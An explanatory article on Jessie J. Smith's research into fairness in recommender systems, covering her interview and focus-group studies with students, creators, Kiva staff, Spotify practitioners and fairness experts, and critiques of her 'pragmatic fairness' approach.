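# Jessie J. Smith on AI Ethics, Algorithmic Fairness and the Radical AI Podcast

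## Who is Jessie J. Smith, and what problem does the research address?

Jessie J. Smith, usually called Jess, is an American information scientist who studies fairness in recommender systems, software that selects and ranks items such as songs, loans or dating profiles for each user. She is also known for the Radical AI podcast, on which, from April 2020 to August 2023, she and Dylan Doyle-Burke interviewed people working on AI ethics.

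Smith earned a degree in software engineering from California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in 2018 and had expected to become a web developer. In an interview, The Good Robot's *Jess Smith on Slowing Down and Teaching AI Ethics*, she said that one semester changed her plans. In the mornings a data science class taught her to write programs that scrape the web, and in the afternoons her degree's only compulsory ethics class covered why scraping can be wrong. She realised that her training had taught her to ask how to make things but never whether to make them. She completed a doctorate in information science at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2025 with the dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025). Her advisers were Casey Fiesler, whose popular articles on technology ethics had led Smith to the programme, and Robin Burke, who introduced her to recommender systems.

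Smith learned a good deal about the subject inside companies. According to her university profile (University of Colorado Boulder, *Jessie J. Smith*), she held internships with research or ethics teams at Microsoft, Spotify, Apple, Adobe and the Allen Institute for AI. From autumn 2022 she also had a Google PhD fellowship. Such fellowships give students money and meetings with company researchers for their own projects, and the students do not necessarily work for the company (University of Colorado Boulder, *INFO Grads Join Big Tech Fellowships*, 2022). The work also received some public money. The US National Science Foundation lists its award 2107577 under *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), the paper that reports the last of the dissertation's studies.

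*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how small neural networks learn arithmetic, lists a Jess Smith as a co-author. It is unclear whether this is Jessie J. Smith, because the paper gives that author's only affiliation as "Independent researcher".

### Unfair to applicants, unfair to employers

One example in Smith's dissertation is a website that recommends vacancies to job seekers. The job seekers are its consumers, the people who receive recommendations. The employers are its providers, the people whose items (here, job advertisements) the system recommends. The site would be unfair to consumers if it recommended lower-paid jobs to women than to men. It would be unfair to a provider if it showed one employer's advertisements to suitable candidates less often than a similar employer's, and the disadvantaged employer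 might have no way of finding out.

Both are harms of allocation, in which a system distributes something valuable badly. Providers compete for exposure, meaning how often the system shows their items and how high in the list. In 2017, the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation, in which a system gives a distorted picture of the world. If the site showed women hardly any engineering jobs, a woman who didn't want to be an engineer wouldn't miss out on a job, but she would still get a false idea of the job market.

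Helping one side can hurt the other. Applicants do best, at least in the short run, from lists that match them closely, and a site can usually match them most confidently with employers it already has plenty of data on. If every list reserves a place for new employers, some applicants will lose a better match. This is why Burke, Smith's adviser, calls recommendation a "multistakeholder" problem.

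Anyone who wants to check the site then has to decide whom to compare. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups, such as women and men, or employers from different countries. Individual fairness requires that the system treat similar people similarly. A site can meet one standard and fail the other. If the jobs at the top of the list pay $50,000 on average for both women and men, the group outcomes are equal, but two women with nearly identical CVs may be shown jobs that pay $35,000 and $65,000. The two ideas stem from similar principles, as Smith notes, citing the computer scientist Reuben Binns, but differ when someone tries to measure them. Group metrics also vary, and might compare one group's share of recommendations with a target, or compare two groups or a dozen with each other.

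None of these comparisons measures fairness directly. Average advertised salary is a proxy, something observable that people measure in place of something they cannot observe. The site's staff might begin with a fairness goal, stated in words, that equally qualified women and men should see equally good jobs. They might then represent that goal with a fairness metric, a number such as the gap in average salary between the top ten jobs on women's lists and on men's. This metric reduces "equally good" to "equally paid" and leaves out hours, commuting and job security. Smith accepts that every proxy simplifies fairness in this way, but she still treats choosing a good one as a critical step because a proxy is the closest anyone can get to measuring fairness.

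To tell better proxies from worse ones she turns to measurement theory, the body of method that social scientists use for things like this, and in particular to a 2021 paper by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. A measure should be reliable, giving similar results for similar inputs. It should also be valid, and Smith adapts from Jacobs and Wallach a list of six checks on validity. Applied to the salary gap, they run roughly as follows:

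| Check | What to ask of the salary gap |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a reasonable measure of fair treatment at all? |
| Content validity | Does it capture the definition of fairness that the staff chose, and nothing more? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with earlier measures of the same thing, and if not, is there a good reason? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up something unrelated, such as regional differences in pay? |
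| Predictive validity | Does it predict other things that ought to go with fair treatment, such as fewer complaints? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to the site, and to its users, once people start steering by this number? |

The last check is easy to neglect. When pupils move up a year based on their test scores, teachers begin to teach to the test, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Similarly, engineers told to close a salary gap could hide the best-paid vacancies from men, which would improve the metric without helping any women.

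### Why a ranking is hard to judge

Computer scientists developed most of their fairness metrics for a simpler task, yes-or-no classification, in which a program predicts, for example, whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The reporters could check its predictions against records of who had later faced new charges, and compare the errors for Black and white defendants. The scandal, with others like it, set off a rush of new definitions and metrics, often with credit scoring as the example.

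Recommendation doesn't meet several of the conditions this method needs. A bank can in principle approve every sound application, but a job site can put only one vacancy first in a list, so helping one employer disadvantages the rest. The lists are also personalised. Two applicants see different jobs partly because they have clicked on different jobs before, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from unfairness and how much from taste, which earlier recommendations may have helped to form.

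One list proves little, because an employer ranked tenth in the morning may be ranked first by the afternoon. Over months, though, a small disadvantage can grow. Fewer people see the advertisement, so fewer click on it, and the system ranks it even lower. Researchers call the general pattern popularity bias, and Smith cites a substantial literature on reducing it.

Above all, recommendations can rarely be checked against a correct answer. Nobody knows the right order of ten vacancies for a given person. Companies commonly use behaviour instead, counting a click or a purchase as a sign that the recommendation was good. Smith borrows an example from Joseph Konstan and Loren Terveen in which a grocery recommender learns to suggest bananas and bread to everybody. Its accuracy is excellent because customers do buy bananas and bread, but it is useless. Behaviour can also be more misleading for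 some people than for others. If older users read more slowly, a system that treats time on the page as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are, and any measure of fairness based on that estimate will be biased too.

There is also no one obvious place to measure fairness. A large recommender system is a chain of programs. One gathers a pool of candidates, others filter and rank them, and another may reorder the final list. A company could find that the ranking stage is fair and miss that the gathering stage left some employers out of the pool.

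Amifa Raj and Michael Ekstrand found in 2022 that many metrics of group fairness for providers share basic properties but can serve different objectives. Imagine that new and established employers post the same number of vacancies, but the new employers' vacancies account for only 30% of what is relevant to the site's applicants. A metric based on statistical parity would give the new employers half of the exposure. One that ties exposure to relevance, which is closer to equal opportunity, would give them 30%. Both could be called fair exposure. Smith worries that an engineer may pick one without knowing that there is a choice, or which one the company would want.

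### The premise of the dissertation

*Measuring the Immeasurable* starts from the premise that people disagree about what fairness is and cannot observe it directly, but that those who build recommender systems still have to act on some version of it.

The disagreement is ethical as well as technical. A utilitarian would have the job site produce as many good matches as possible, and could accept a system that served a minority badly if the total rose. John Rawls allowed inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. Someone who thinks in terms of duties might promise every new employer a minimum of exposure and keep that promise regardless of its effect on the averages. Ubuntu, a family of African ethical traditions that Smith sets beside the Western ones, puts relationships and the good of the community first, and on this view the answer would change from place to place. Smith points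 out that engineers have mostly worked from the Western theories because rules and totals are easier to quantify than relationships. She quotes a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, which argues that mathematics alone cannot settle the choice between irreconcilable definitions.

Smith partly accepts the objection that nobody should try to measure fairness. She says that not building a system is a legitimate choice when no suitable metric exists and unfairness would put people at high risk. But she thinks that practitioners, the people in a company whose work shapes a machine-learning system, seldom have that choice. She asks them to learn what the different approaches would do, choose one based on their organisation's values and the people it affects, and take responsibility for the result. This is sensible advice for an engineer whose employer will launch the product regardless,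 but it is less useful to someone outside the company who thinks the product should not exist.

The dissertation does not offer its own definition of fairness. Smith borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for a satisfactory result when limits of time, information or power rule out the best one. She calls the path from business constraints to imperfect but satisfactory evaluations "pragmatic fairness". She also thinks the field has skipped the step of choosing a definition. Researchers tend to assume that someone has already chosen the right one for the setting, then build metrics to fit it, and they rarely ask the people affected.

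Smith's own approach was to ask people about it in five studies. Four used interviews, with 30 university students as consumers of recommendations, 23 people at the microlending platform Kiva, 15 practitioners at Spotify, and 21 experts on machine-learning fairness or recommender systems. The other used focus groups with 13 providers (content creators and dating-app users). The total of 102 people matches the abstract's "over 100", though Smith left two of the 23 Kiva transcripts out of the analysis because they were pilot interviews for a different project.

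The first two studies are about what users want, the Kiva and Spotify studies are about what practitioners know and need, and the last is about what good practice could look like under real constraints. All five are qualitative, and Smith does not present them as surveys of opinion. She describes the themes she drew from the transcripts as interpretations that another researcher might not reproduce, and says her own position (white, queer, middle-class, a software engineer by training) helped shape them.

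The studies are also joint work, and Smith's role in them varied. She designed and ran the sessions with providers, experts and Spotify staff, and was an intern at Spotify when she ran the sessions there. Nasim Sonboli was first author of the student study, for which Smith conducted several of the interviews and led the analysis. At Kiva, Smith's co-authors, including the platform's head of data science, did all the interviews, and Smith then led the sorting of the staff's comments into distinct ideas of fairness.

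## What do users, creators and a lender's staff each call fair?

Smith and her co-authors began with consumers, interviewing 30 students at the University of Colorado Boulder for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (Sonboli, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The 18 women and 12 men were aged 18 to 32, and half studied computing or a related field.

The interviewers first asked for the students' "folk theories", the informal explanations people form of how a technology works. Some were quite good. One student explained that if many people who buy a hammock also buy a sleeping bag, a shop might recommend sleeping bags to the next hammock buyer, which is roughly how many recommender systems work. But very few students had ever thought about fairness to providers. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, though most still weren't sure how it would affect their own recommendations.

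To make the question concrete, the interviewers asked the students to imagine lending money on Kiva, a nonprofit website where people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to ordinary credit. The borrowers are the providers, and those near the top of a lender's list are more likely to get funding. Suppose that Kiva moved some borrowers up and others down for the sake of fairness. The students considered three ways of handling this:

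- Kiva gives no explanation.
- A general notice above the list tells lenders that some recommendations may differ because of "fairness goals".
- Each borrower whom Kiva has moved up carries a label giving the reason.

The interviewers also asked about a toggle that would let lenders switch between a purely personalised list and a "fair" one.

Most students rejected the first design and wanted Kiva to tell them about the change, but they agreed less about how it should do so. Several preferred one general notice, perhaps with more detail underneath about why a particular region gets too little funding. Others discussed the individual labels and asked for short, simple sentences. The researchers did not report how many students preferred each design.

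Some students thought an unexplained adjustment would be manipulative because it would steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. One wanted a brief note about the change and then the whole list, with nobody singled out, which would rule out the individual labels. Sonboli and colleagues concluded that an explanation should state the fairness goal and the reason for it, and should not push users towards a decision. The last condition is hard to meet, because the order of a list influences people even with a note above it. A toggle comes closer, but if most lenders switched the adjustment off, the borrowers it was meant to help would gain little.

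It is also unclear how much the students cared. They were a convenience sample, and the researchers warn that students may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. It is awkward to sound indifferent to poor borrowers, and the same students might care less about restaurants on a food delivery app. The researchers suggest testing this with anonymous questionnaires or with experiments that record what people choose.

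### Creators and dating-app users write their own metrics

For the second study, Smith asked providers to devise their own fairness metrics. *Recommend Me?* (Smith, Satwani et al., 2024) describes four online focus groups, two with a total of six content creators and two with a total of seven dating-app users. Smith did not define fairness for the participants because she wanted to hear their definitions. In each 90-minute session, they recalled times when a platform had treated them unfairly, wrote fairness goals for one platform, and turned at least one goal into a metric, specifying what data it needed and what result would count as fair.

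The creators mostly complained of too little exposure. One, who had fewer than 500 followers, saw people with tens of thousands doing similar work and didn't expect ever to catch up. Others said platforms had removed or hidden their posts without a clear reason, including a dance video that a platform judged "too sexual" although the dancer was fully clothed.

The dating-app users more often complained about being shown to the wrong people. A woman who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men and felt this wasted everybody's time. A nonbinary participant suspected the app was sorting people into men and women by their photographs. Another had received a racist message from someone outside the preferences they had set.

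These accounts are good evidence of how the platforms felt to use, but weaker evidence of what the algorithms were doing. Most participants said they didn't know how the algorithms worked. A creator with few followers can't easily tell whether the ranking is at fault or people aren't interested in the work. One creator thought Instagram was suppressing everybody. If so, a metric that compared creators with each other would not detect it.

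Both groups said they wanted equal exposure, but they meant different things by it. Several creators thought exposure should depend on the quality of the work and not on who made it, which would require a measure of quality that researchers don't yet have. Most of the dating-app users wanted everyone to have an equal chance of being seen, whatever the "quality" of their profile, and several added that the right people should see them. More exposure could make things worse for these users, although researchers sometimes treat it as a guarantee of fairness to providers.

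One creator proposed measuring fairness by the share of a person's feed that came from small accounts. A dating-app user wanted to count how many profiles an app showed to people who would never consider them. Another would call an app fair if it showed a user's profile to at least 50–60% of the people that user hoped to reach.

A creator of movement videos proposed that the average exposure of different demographic groups should be "within 5% of each other", which could mean within five percentage points or within a relative difference of 5%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure means the share of an account's followers who see a typical post, and that it averages 12% for men's accounts and 9% for women's. The gap is three percentage points, so the platform passes under the first reading. Under the second it fails, because the women's average is 25% lower than the men's and would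 have to rise to at least 11.4%.

The percentage-point version also becomes more lenient as exposure falls. Averages of 4% and 0.5% would pass, although one group gets eight times as much exposure as the other. On either reading, an average can hide the advantage of big accounts that the creators complained about. If nine accounts each reach 3% of their followers and the tenth reaches 93%, the average is 12%, the same as if all ten reached 12%.

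In one of the creators' groups, an illustrator said that AI-generated art was theft from artists they knew, who were now losing views, and that Instagram ought to ban it. Another member, who made AI-generated art, thought that banning or hiding it would be unfair. A more precise rule wouldn't have settled the argument, because they disagreed about whether these images should compete for exposure at all. A platform could satisfy the 5% rule with or without a ban, but either way one of them would think the platform less fair.

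The dating-app users found a similar conflict in their own wishes. They wanted apps to show people a wider range of profiles, which might reduce discrimination, but they also wanted apps to respect the preferences people had set, partly for safety. One user pointed out that trans people already get matched with people who abuse them. Jevan Hutson and colleagues argued in 2018 that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to override users' preferences, because those preferences can reflect and amplify prejudice in society. Smith and colleagues accept that this limits their method, because asking users to design the metric may not be appropriate when a platform's wider fairness goals conflict with what its users want.

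Smith recruited participants through social media and through Slack channels where the team had contacts. Nine of the 13 participants were White women, and all seven dating-app users were between 20 and 30. The researchers say the study probably missed kinds of unfairness that other people experience. A later study, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), drew on a larger group of 40 job seekers, companies, recruiters and other job-portal employees. Its researchers also designed fairness definitions and metrics with the participants, then tried to match them to existing metrics.

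### When the metric becomes the target

Some participants distrusted the idea of measuring fairness with a metric. One dating-app user worried that developers would treat the metric as the last step and, as long as the number stayed above a threshold, stop caring about experiences of unfairness that it didn't capture. This would be another example of Goodhart's law, like teachers teaching to the test.

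Another participant described a worse version, in which a platform meets its target by driving away the people the target was meant to protect. For example, an app might promise to show at least half of its trans users mainly to people they want to meet, but do so for only 40 out of 100. If 30 of the other 60 get fed up and leave, the figure becomes 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the app meets its target without having treated anybody better. Anyone using such a metric would also need to track who leaves.

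A platform can also seem fairer without becoming fairer. One dating-app user said that a glimpse of how the app worked would make it seem more fair, "Even if it isn't." Conversely, users can see recommendations as unfair even when they meet a theoretical standard of fairness, according to a 2021 paper by Mehdi Elahi and colleagues that Smith cites. She leaves open which kind of fairness a company should aim for, and the question comes up again in her interviews with experts.

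A survey and a count of exposure seem to measure different things, and a company would probably need both. A survey could identify a dating-app user who feels unsafe, which a count of exposure would miss. But it could not identify an employer who doesn't know that hardly anyone sees its job advertisements. Transparency helps in the employer's case because it lets people check what a system does, though, as Smith and colleagues note, it isn't itself a claim about how a system should distribute benefits.

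Smith acknowledges that users who volunteer for such studies may care more about fairness than most, may not act as they say they would, and may call something fair because it suits them. She still argues that "even imperfect stakeholder inclusion may be more beneficial than complete exclusion". The focus groups give this some support, since they revealed harms from exposure that a standard metric might have counted as a benefit. But nobody has yet put the participants' metrics into practice, so it is unknown whether they would make a platform fairer. Smith also cites work by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which people who helped to design an algorithm came to believe that it was fair. That is evidence about whether people feel an algorithm is fair, and a company could produce the same feeling with a consultation that changed very little.

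### Four ideas of fairness at Kiva

The third study, *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023), drew on interviews with staff rather than users, speaking to 23 employees from nine teams at the real Kiva. Kiva's head of data science helped find the first interviewees, who then suggested others. By 2022 Kiva had lent $1.82 billion to 4.5 million borrowers in 79 countries, with money from 2.1 million lenders and a repayment rate of 96.4%.

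Outside the United States, a local lending partner has often paid a Kiva borrower before the loan appears on the website, which is not quite the situation the students imagined. Kiva's lenders then replace the partner's money. A low place in the list may therefore do the borrower no harm, but it may make the partner less willing to lend to similar people in future.

The researchers first tried to sort the staff's comments by the people they were about, such as lenders or borrowers, but the comments didn't divide neatly. They then sorted them by "fairness logic", the principle by which someone in an organisation decides what is fair. They took the four logics from Western ethical theories.

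| Fairness logic | What it treats as fair | What would go at the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The best overall outcome | Loans likely to do the most good, or loans with the lowest risk |
| Contract | Equal opportunity for borrowers | Loans that lenders tend to underfund |
| Character | Support for the borrowers whom lenders judge worthy | Loans that are already popular with lenders |
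| Duty | Keeping to the organisation's rules and responsibilities | It depends on the rule: for example, any loan that has not yet had a turn on the first page |

The example for duty is invented, because the researchers did not match that logic to a ranking. They call it a "meta" logic, since a rule could require any of the other three. One employee thought Kiva's duty was to avoid adding to systemic racism, while another stressed protecting lenders' money. A third rejected the idea that Kiva was just a marketplace, with no blame for loans that went unfunded. Kiva deliberately lists slightly more loans than its lenders can fund, and its algorithm decides which ones lenders see.

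The other logics are less clear in practice than in the table. Kiva uses a scorecard to estimate how much good a loan will do, based on the type of loan, poverty in the country and the lending partner's record. But one employee found it hard to call any loan the most valuable when everybody needed some help. Equal opportunity depends on where it is measured. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, but on Kiva they are much more likely than men to get funding. A rule that favours groups underfunded on Kiva would therefore help men, while one based on worldwide access to finance would help women.

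"Character" is the loosest fit. The term comes from Aristotle's virtue ethics, but at Kiva it mostly described lenders choosing borrowers whose appearance they liked. Staff said many lenders relied on the borrower's photograph, and one worried about people who didn't feel like smiling that day or came from cultures where people smile less in pictures. A ranking based on popularity would pass these judgements on to the next lender, which lenders might find satisfying but borrowers would have less reason to call fair.

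### Where the logics conflict

The researchers found three main tensions. They left duty out of them because the staff did not agree on which duties came first.

The consequence logic contains a tension between doing the most good and taking the least risk. Kiva's research had found that many of the most helpful loans are also risky, because moving someone out of financial insecurity can mean lending to a person who may not be able to repay. Lenders may lose money and have less to lend again if Kiva favours these loans, but some of the people it exists to serve will miss out if it avoids them.

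One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, since a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. The argument is partly right. If safe borrowers repay and the lender relends the same $25 three times, it funds $100 of loans in total. A risky loan that is never repaid would have to do as much good as those four loans combined. Some risky loans might do that much good, but a repayment rate alone can't identify them.

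Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' ideas of who deserves help. Staff had heard lenders refuse to support beauty salons because they didn't seem important. Many lenders preferred women, though in some countries a man may be the only earner in his household. Loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia also filled more slowly than loans in Africa. Kiva can counter these preferences by moving neglected borrowers up the list, but if it does this so much that lenders leave, there will be less money for all borrowers.

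The last tension is between equal opportunity and keeping the system running (contract versus consequence). Kiva has to keep enough money circulating to repay lenders, fund its partners and keep operating. Favouring the borrowers with the worst prospects could steer lenders towards risks they would not have chosen, and one employee feared that lenders who lost money this way would feel "betrayed or misled". Favouring safe loans would protect Kiva but could reproduce the inequality it was set up to reduce.

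The student interviews suggested that an explanation might make lenders more willing to accept the adjustment. The Kiva staff were less sure that lenders wanted an explanation, and one thought that most lenders just wanted to find an appealing story, do something nice and get on with their day. Neither study settles the question, because the staff were guessing about lenders and the students were only pretending to be lenders. Smith and colleagues still describe the students as "lenders" when they cite the earlier result.

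The researchers suggest that Kiva could combine several logics and give them different weights in different places. Its page of recommended loans already has several rows, so one row could show neglected regions and another could show loans with high impact scores. Kiva could also work out which logic each lender seems to follow and rank loans to match. This would probably keep lenders happy, but the ranking would then depend largely on the same preferences that the equal-opportunity logic is supposed to correct. Borrowers might weight the logics differently, but the study included only Kiva's staff, who could give only their impressions of what borrowers would think fair.

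## How can a company measure fairness within its limits?

A company that has settled on an idea of fairness, such as one of the four at Kiva, still needs a metric for it, and researchers have published dozens. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, warned that a team in a hurry may choose one with no way of knowing whether it is a good start. Other researchers had built a decision tree to help with this choice, but it was for yes-or-no classification. To use it, engineers also had to say whether their interventions were "punitive or assistive", policy jargon that many of them wouldn't know.

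While she was an intern at Spotify, the music-streaming company, Smith built a decision tree for choosing fairness metrics for recommender systems and tried it out with people who worked there. Each series of choices in the tree leads to a metric. *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023) presents the work. To find the metrics, Smith began with 42 papers and dropped those that introduced no new metric or that assumed someone knew the correct ranking. Of the 24 papers left, 14 had metrics for providers, nine had metrics for consumers and one had metrics for both.

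Fifteen practitioners then used the tree in interviews. Each named a system they knew and a harm it might cause, then tried to follow the tree to a suitable metric. The researchers revised the tree five times during the interviews and once more at the end, and they still call it a draft for others to work on.

### Four choices about one playlist

Here is an invented example. Someone at a streaming service worries that its playlists neglect little-known artists.

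The tree's first question is whether the harm falls on providers or consumers. Artists are providers, but the same worry could be about listeners who never hear anything new. Suppose the employee chooses the artists.

The next choice is between individual and group metrics. An individual metric would measure whether two artists whose songs suit a listener equally well get similar treatment. The employee is worried about little-known artists in general, so a group metric fits better. For groups of providers, the tree also includes a choice between comparing one group with a target and comparing several groups with each other. The employee picks a target of 30%.

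Then the tree asks whether the problem is that the group is missing from recommendations overall or that it ranks too low. Suppose every playlist has ten places, and little-known artists always get places 8, 9 and 10. They have 30% of all places, so the service meets the target. But they have none of the top five, so it fails a test of rank. (Nobody could hit 30% exactly in five places. One song would be 20% and two would be 40%, so someone would have to decide whether one is enough.)

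Last, the employee chooses the exact fairness goal, which could be a fixed share of the top places, as above, or a ranking by how useful the songs are to listeners. If listeners really do like those three songs least, the playlist is fair by the second standard. But the service probably estimates what people like from past listening, and it has less of that data for artists few people have heard.

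### Where the practitioners got stuck

The practitioners misjudged how difficult some choices were. Four said that choosing between group and individual fairness was one of the easiest steps, but the researchers judged that all four had picked the option that fitted their problem less well. One of them chose individual fairness despite wanting to know whether the system stereotyped creators from different countries, which requires comparing groups.

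Four practitioners found the choice between overall distribution and rank the hardest, and three of them said they didn't understand some of the technical terms. The earlier mistake may do more damage, since people who think they understand a term are unlikely to ask about it. A company might still aim its training at the choice between distribution and rank, because people complain about that step.

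At the last step, one practitioner took what they called the easiest path, which led to a metric about "utility". The company's business goals used the same word, so a product manager would be easier to persuade. Smith considers this a valid reason, because a correct metric that nobody understands is unlikely to change decisions. But she wants teams to work out what they lose by choosing the easier metric.

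Some of the difficulty came from having more than one suitable metric, not from lack of knowledge. A practitioner worried about little-known creators thought it would be appropriate to compare their exposure either with a target or with another group's exposure. Smith concluded that several metrics can suit one problem equally well, and that a tree of either-or questions may have made the choice harder than necessary. In the playlist example, the employee would learn more from running both tests than from choosing between them.

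Few of the practitioners wanted to make these decisions alone. Some thought product managers should decide whom to prioritise and engineers should decide where in the system to measure. But at one practitioner's previous employer, whichever engineer was writing the code ended up making the decisions.

The study doesn't show that the tree leads people to better metrics, because nobody compared their choices with those of people working without it. All 15 people also worked for one large company with a team that studied the impact of its algorithms. A small company without such a team would probably struggle more.

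### Fair in the data or fair to the user

For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith interviewed 21 experts, 10 from universities and 11 from industry, about how companies evaluate fairness and how they could do it better. The experts disagreed about whether a company should aim for a system that is fair by some overall measure or one that its users experience as fair.

Several doubted there was much point in improving a number if no user could tell. One suggested looking for differences big enough for users to notice. Users might not see a difference between unfairness scores of 0.05 and 0.08, but they would probably notice 0.25.

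Others thought users' impressions were a poor guide. One expert imagined a search engine that gave left-leaning and right-leaning news sites equal weight for everyone, which might be fair across the population but would annoy a user who wanted only one kind. Another said a niche creator who already gets as much exposure as they deserve may still complain, hoping for more. Smith says each approach disadvantages somebody.

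### Three constraints and what people settle for

Whichever kind of fairness they preferred, the experts said three constraints led them to settle for what was good enough: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for buy-in from leadership.

Competing interests arise partly because the team that evaluates a model is often separate from the team that builds it, and the builders want to launch quickly. One expert had heard modelling teams tell evaluators that they were interested but too busy, and to come back in three to six months.

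Three experts responded by setting no minimum standard of fairness. They looked for the fairest model that kept a business metric within an agreed limit. Suppose a streaming service has three models to choose from, again with invented figures:

| Model | Gap in exposure between two groups of artists | Change in listening time |
|---|---|---|
| A (in use now) | 12 percentage points | None |
| B | 6 percentage points | Down 0.4% |
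| C | 2 percentage points | Down 1.5% |

If managers will accept a fall in listening of up to 0.5%, the service should switch to B. If they allow only 0.3%, it keeps A. Smith suggests that, ideally, a company might do the reverse, setting a fairness limit and getting the best business result within it. With a maximum gap of 3 points, it would choose C. In the experts' version, only listening time has to meet a standard, and the company picks the fairest option that meets it.

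Evaluators often lack the power to choose a definition of fairness, so they use one chosen by the law or someone more senior. They may also lack access to the people affected. One expert said their company considered it too risky to ask users about unreleased features, even under a confidentiality agreement. Another expert's team instead used test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to each. This could reveal an obviously bad recommendation, but the team still had to guess what a nurse in Bangladesh would think of the rest.

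Many companies don't have the demographic data needed to compare groups. One expert suggested using the Gini coefficient instead, which is 0 if every artist gets the same exposure and close to 1 if one artist gets nearly all of it. It requires no information about who the artists are, but it can't show who gets less exposure. If equal numbers of men and women swapped their exposure figures, the coefficient would stay the same.

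A company's support for fairness work usually depends on money. Several experts said that the work had to help revenue, or at least not harm it, and that executives preferred simple metrics. Some teams therefore started with complaints on social media, which already worried the company. Smith points out that with this approach, somebody has to be harmed before anyone looks for the problem.

Another way to win support is to compare groups that matter to the business, such as large and small music producers, instead of groups defined by race or gender. Smith notes that the two kinds of groups may overlap, because poorer musicians can't afford as much marketing or as good recording equipment. To measure the overlap, a company would need demographic data, which it often doesn't have.

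### Cheap improvements and expensive ones

Some of the experts' suggestions would require very few resources. One was to write down in plain English what a rise in the metric would mean for a particular person, and then look for ways to raise the metric without advancing the original goal. This would quickly expose the weakness of the 30% target for playlists, which the service can meet by putting three little-known artists at the bottom of every list.

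Others suggested involving evaluators early and agreeing in advance how the company would use the results. One expert had seen a team use "fairness" for almost any need other than profit, and recommended saying exactly what the problem is. Some of the Spotify practitioners had also found the word confusing.

Involving users takes more money and skill. A company could follow the example of Smith's focus groups, in which providers designed their own metrics, but one expert warned against sending someone who is only good at building models to ask a punk band how it feels about recommendations. Two experts proposed citizen panels, in which ordinary people, ideally chosen at random, hear from specialists and then make decisions such as which of two or three metrics a company should use. Smith likes the idea but notes that the panels funded by OpenAI and Meta gave the public a say in only a narrow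 set of decisions. Panel members had little room to question whether a model should exist.

### Is "good enough" good enough?

Smith's philosophical case for pragmatic fairness draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who contrasts the search for perfectly just arrangements with comparisons between the options people actually have. Sen argues that we can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfect justice would be, and that knowing might not help us much. (Smith borrows Sen's Sanskrit terms for the contrast, *niti* and *nyaya*, but reverses them. For Sen, *nyaya* is the justice that is realised in people's lives.)

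The streaming service can see that model B has a smaller gap than model A without a theory of the perfect playlist. But the comparison is only this easy once people agree on what counts as better. When Kiva moves a risky loan up the list, the result is fairer by one of its staff's ideas of fairness and less fair by another. Sen's argument shows that a company can do without an ideal, but it doesn't settle such disagreements.

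Smith also cites Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, who argued in 2020 that many fairness metrics assume the world is otherwise just and can do harm when applied in the real world. One of the experts argued more bluntly that a team that brings in no revenue will disappear, along with its fairness work.

One objection is that working within business limits makes them seem legitimate. If managers allow a 0.5% fall in listening and the evaluators report that B is the fairest model possible, a decision about money starts to look like a fact about fairness. Smith concedes that test accounts, simplified metrics and waiting for complaints could all make harm worse, and that a field that did only this kind of work might reinforce existing power structures.

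Smith thinks the field needs some people to work on reforming biased systems and others to push for abolishing them. A session at the 2023 meeting of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, revealed a deep split between researchers on these two approaches. If everyone pushed for abolition, companies could do more harm unchecked in the meantime, but the system might remain fundamentally flawed if everyone worked on reform.

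This is a reasonable view of how a research field should divide its effort, but it is less useful to an employee deciding whether to approve model B. Although Smith accepts that some systems should not be built, pragmatic fairness has no test for identifying them and no minimum standard for a satisfactory result.

Critics can also object that a completed checklist may be mistaken for ethics, since a company can run one narrow evaluation and announce that it has dealt with fairness. Smith responds that companies should say openly whom an evaluation favours and whom it disadvantages, and should remember that a fair system can still be unsafe or invade people's privacy. She would rather help practitioners reason about trade-offs than give them a list of instructions. She also hopes that companies with strong fairness programmes will publish more about them, so that companies without one risk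 looking bad.

This objection is harder to answer because she also recommends presenting fairness to executives as a way to improve the brand, avoid bad publicity and keep users. That argument may well get the work funded, but an executive persuaded by it has little reason to pay for a thorough evaluation if a superficial one looks just as good.

### The view from the engineers

An independent study, *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial check on Smith's account. It is based on 2022 interviews with 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year.

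All 11 engineers said they spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, while more than half of it went to building and testing models. Most were neutral about whether they should have more time for fairness. Their companies all had fairness teams, but most of the engineers could decide whether to act on those teams' feedback. One said they would normally just remove a feature from the model if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. Smith's experts described much the same satisficing.

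The engineers also complained that fairness teams usually joined after a system was already running, sometimes commented on outdated designs and used terms the engineers didn't know. Smith's experts had complained that modelling teams had no time for them. The two groups may not have worked at the same companies, but each complaint helps to explain the other. An evaluator who arrives late asks for changes that take a lot of work, and a busy engineer has little reason to invite one early.

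The interviews also suggest that a decision tree would solve only part of the problem. The engineers typically began with metrics from their own earlier projects and wrote more than five new ones by the end. One had no time to study the research seriously, and a decision tree could help with that. But others had thousands of groups to compare and too little data on many of them. They also couldn't test a system fully before launch, because its effects depend on how users respond.

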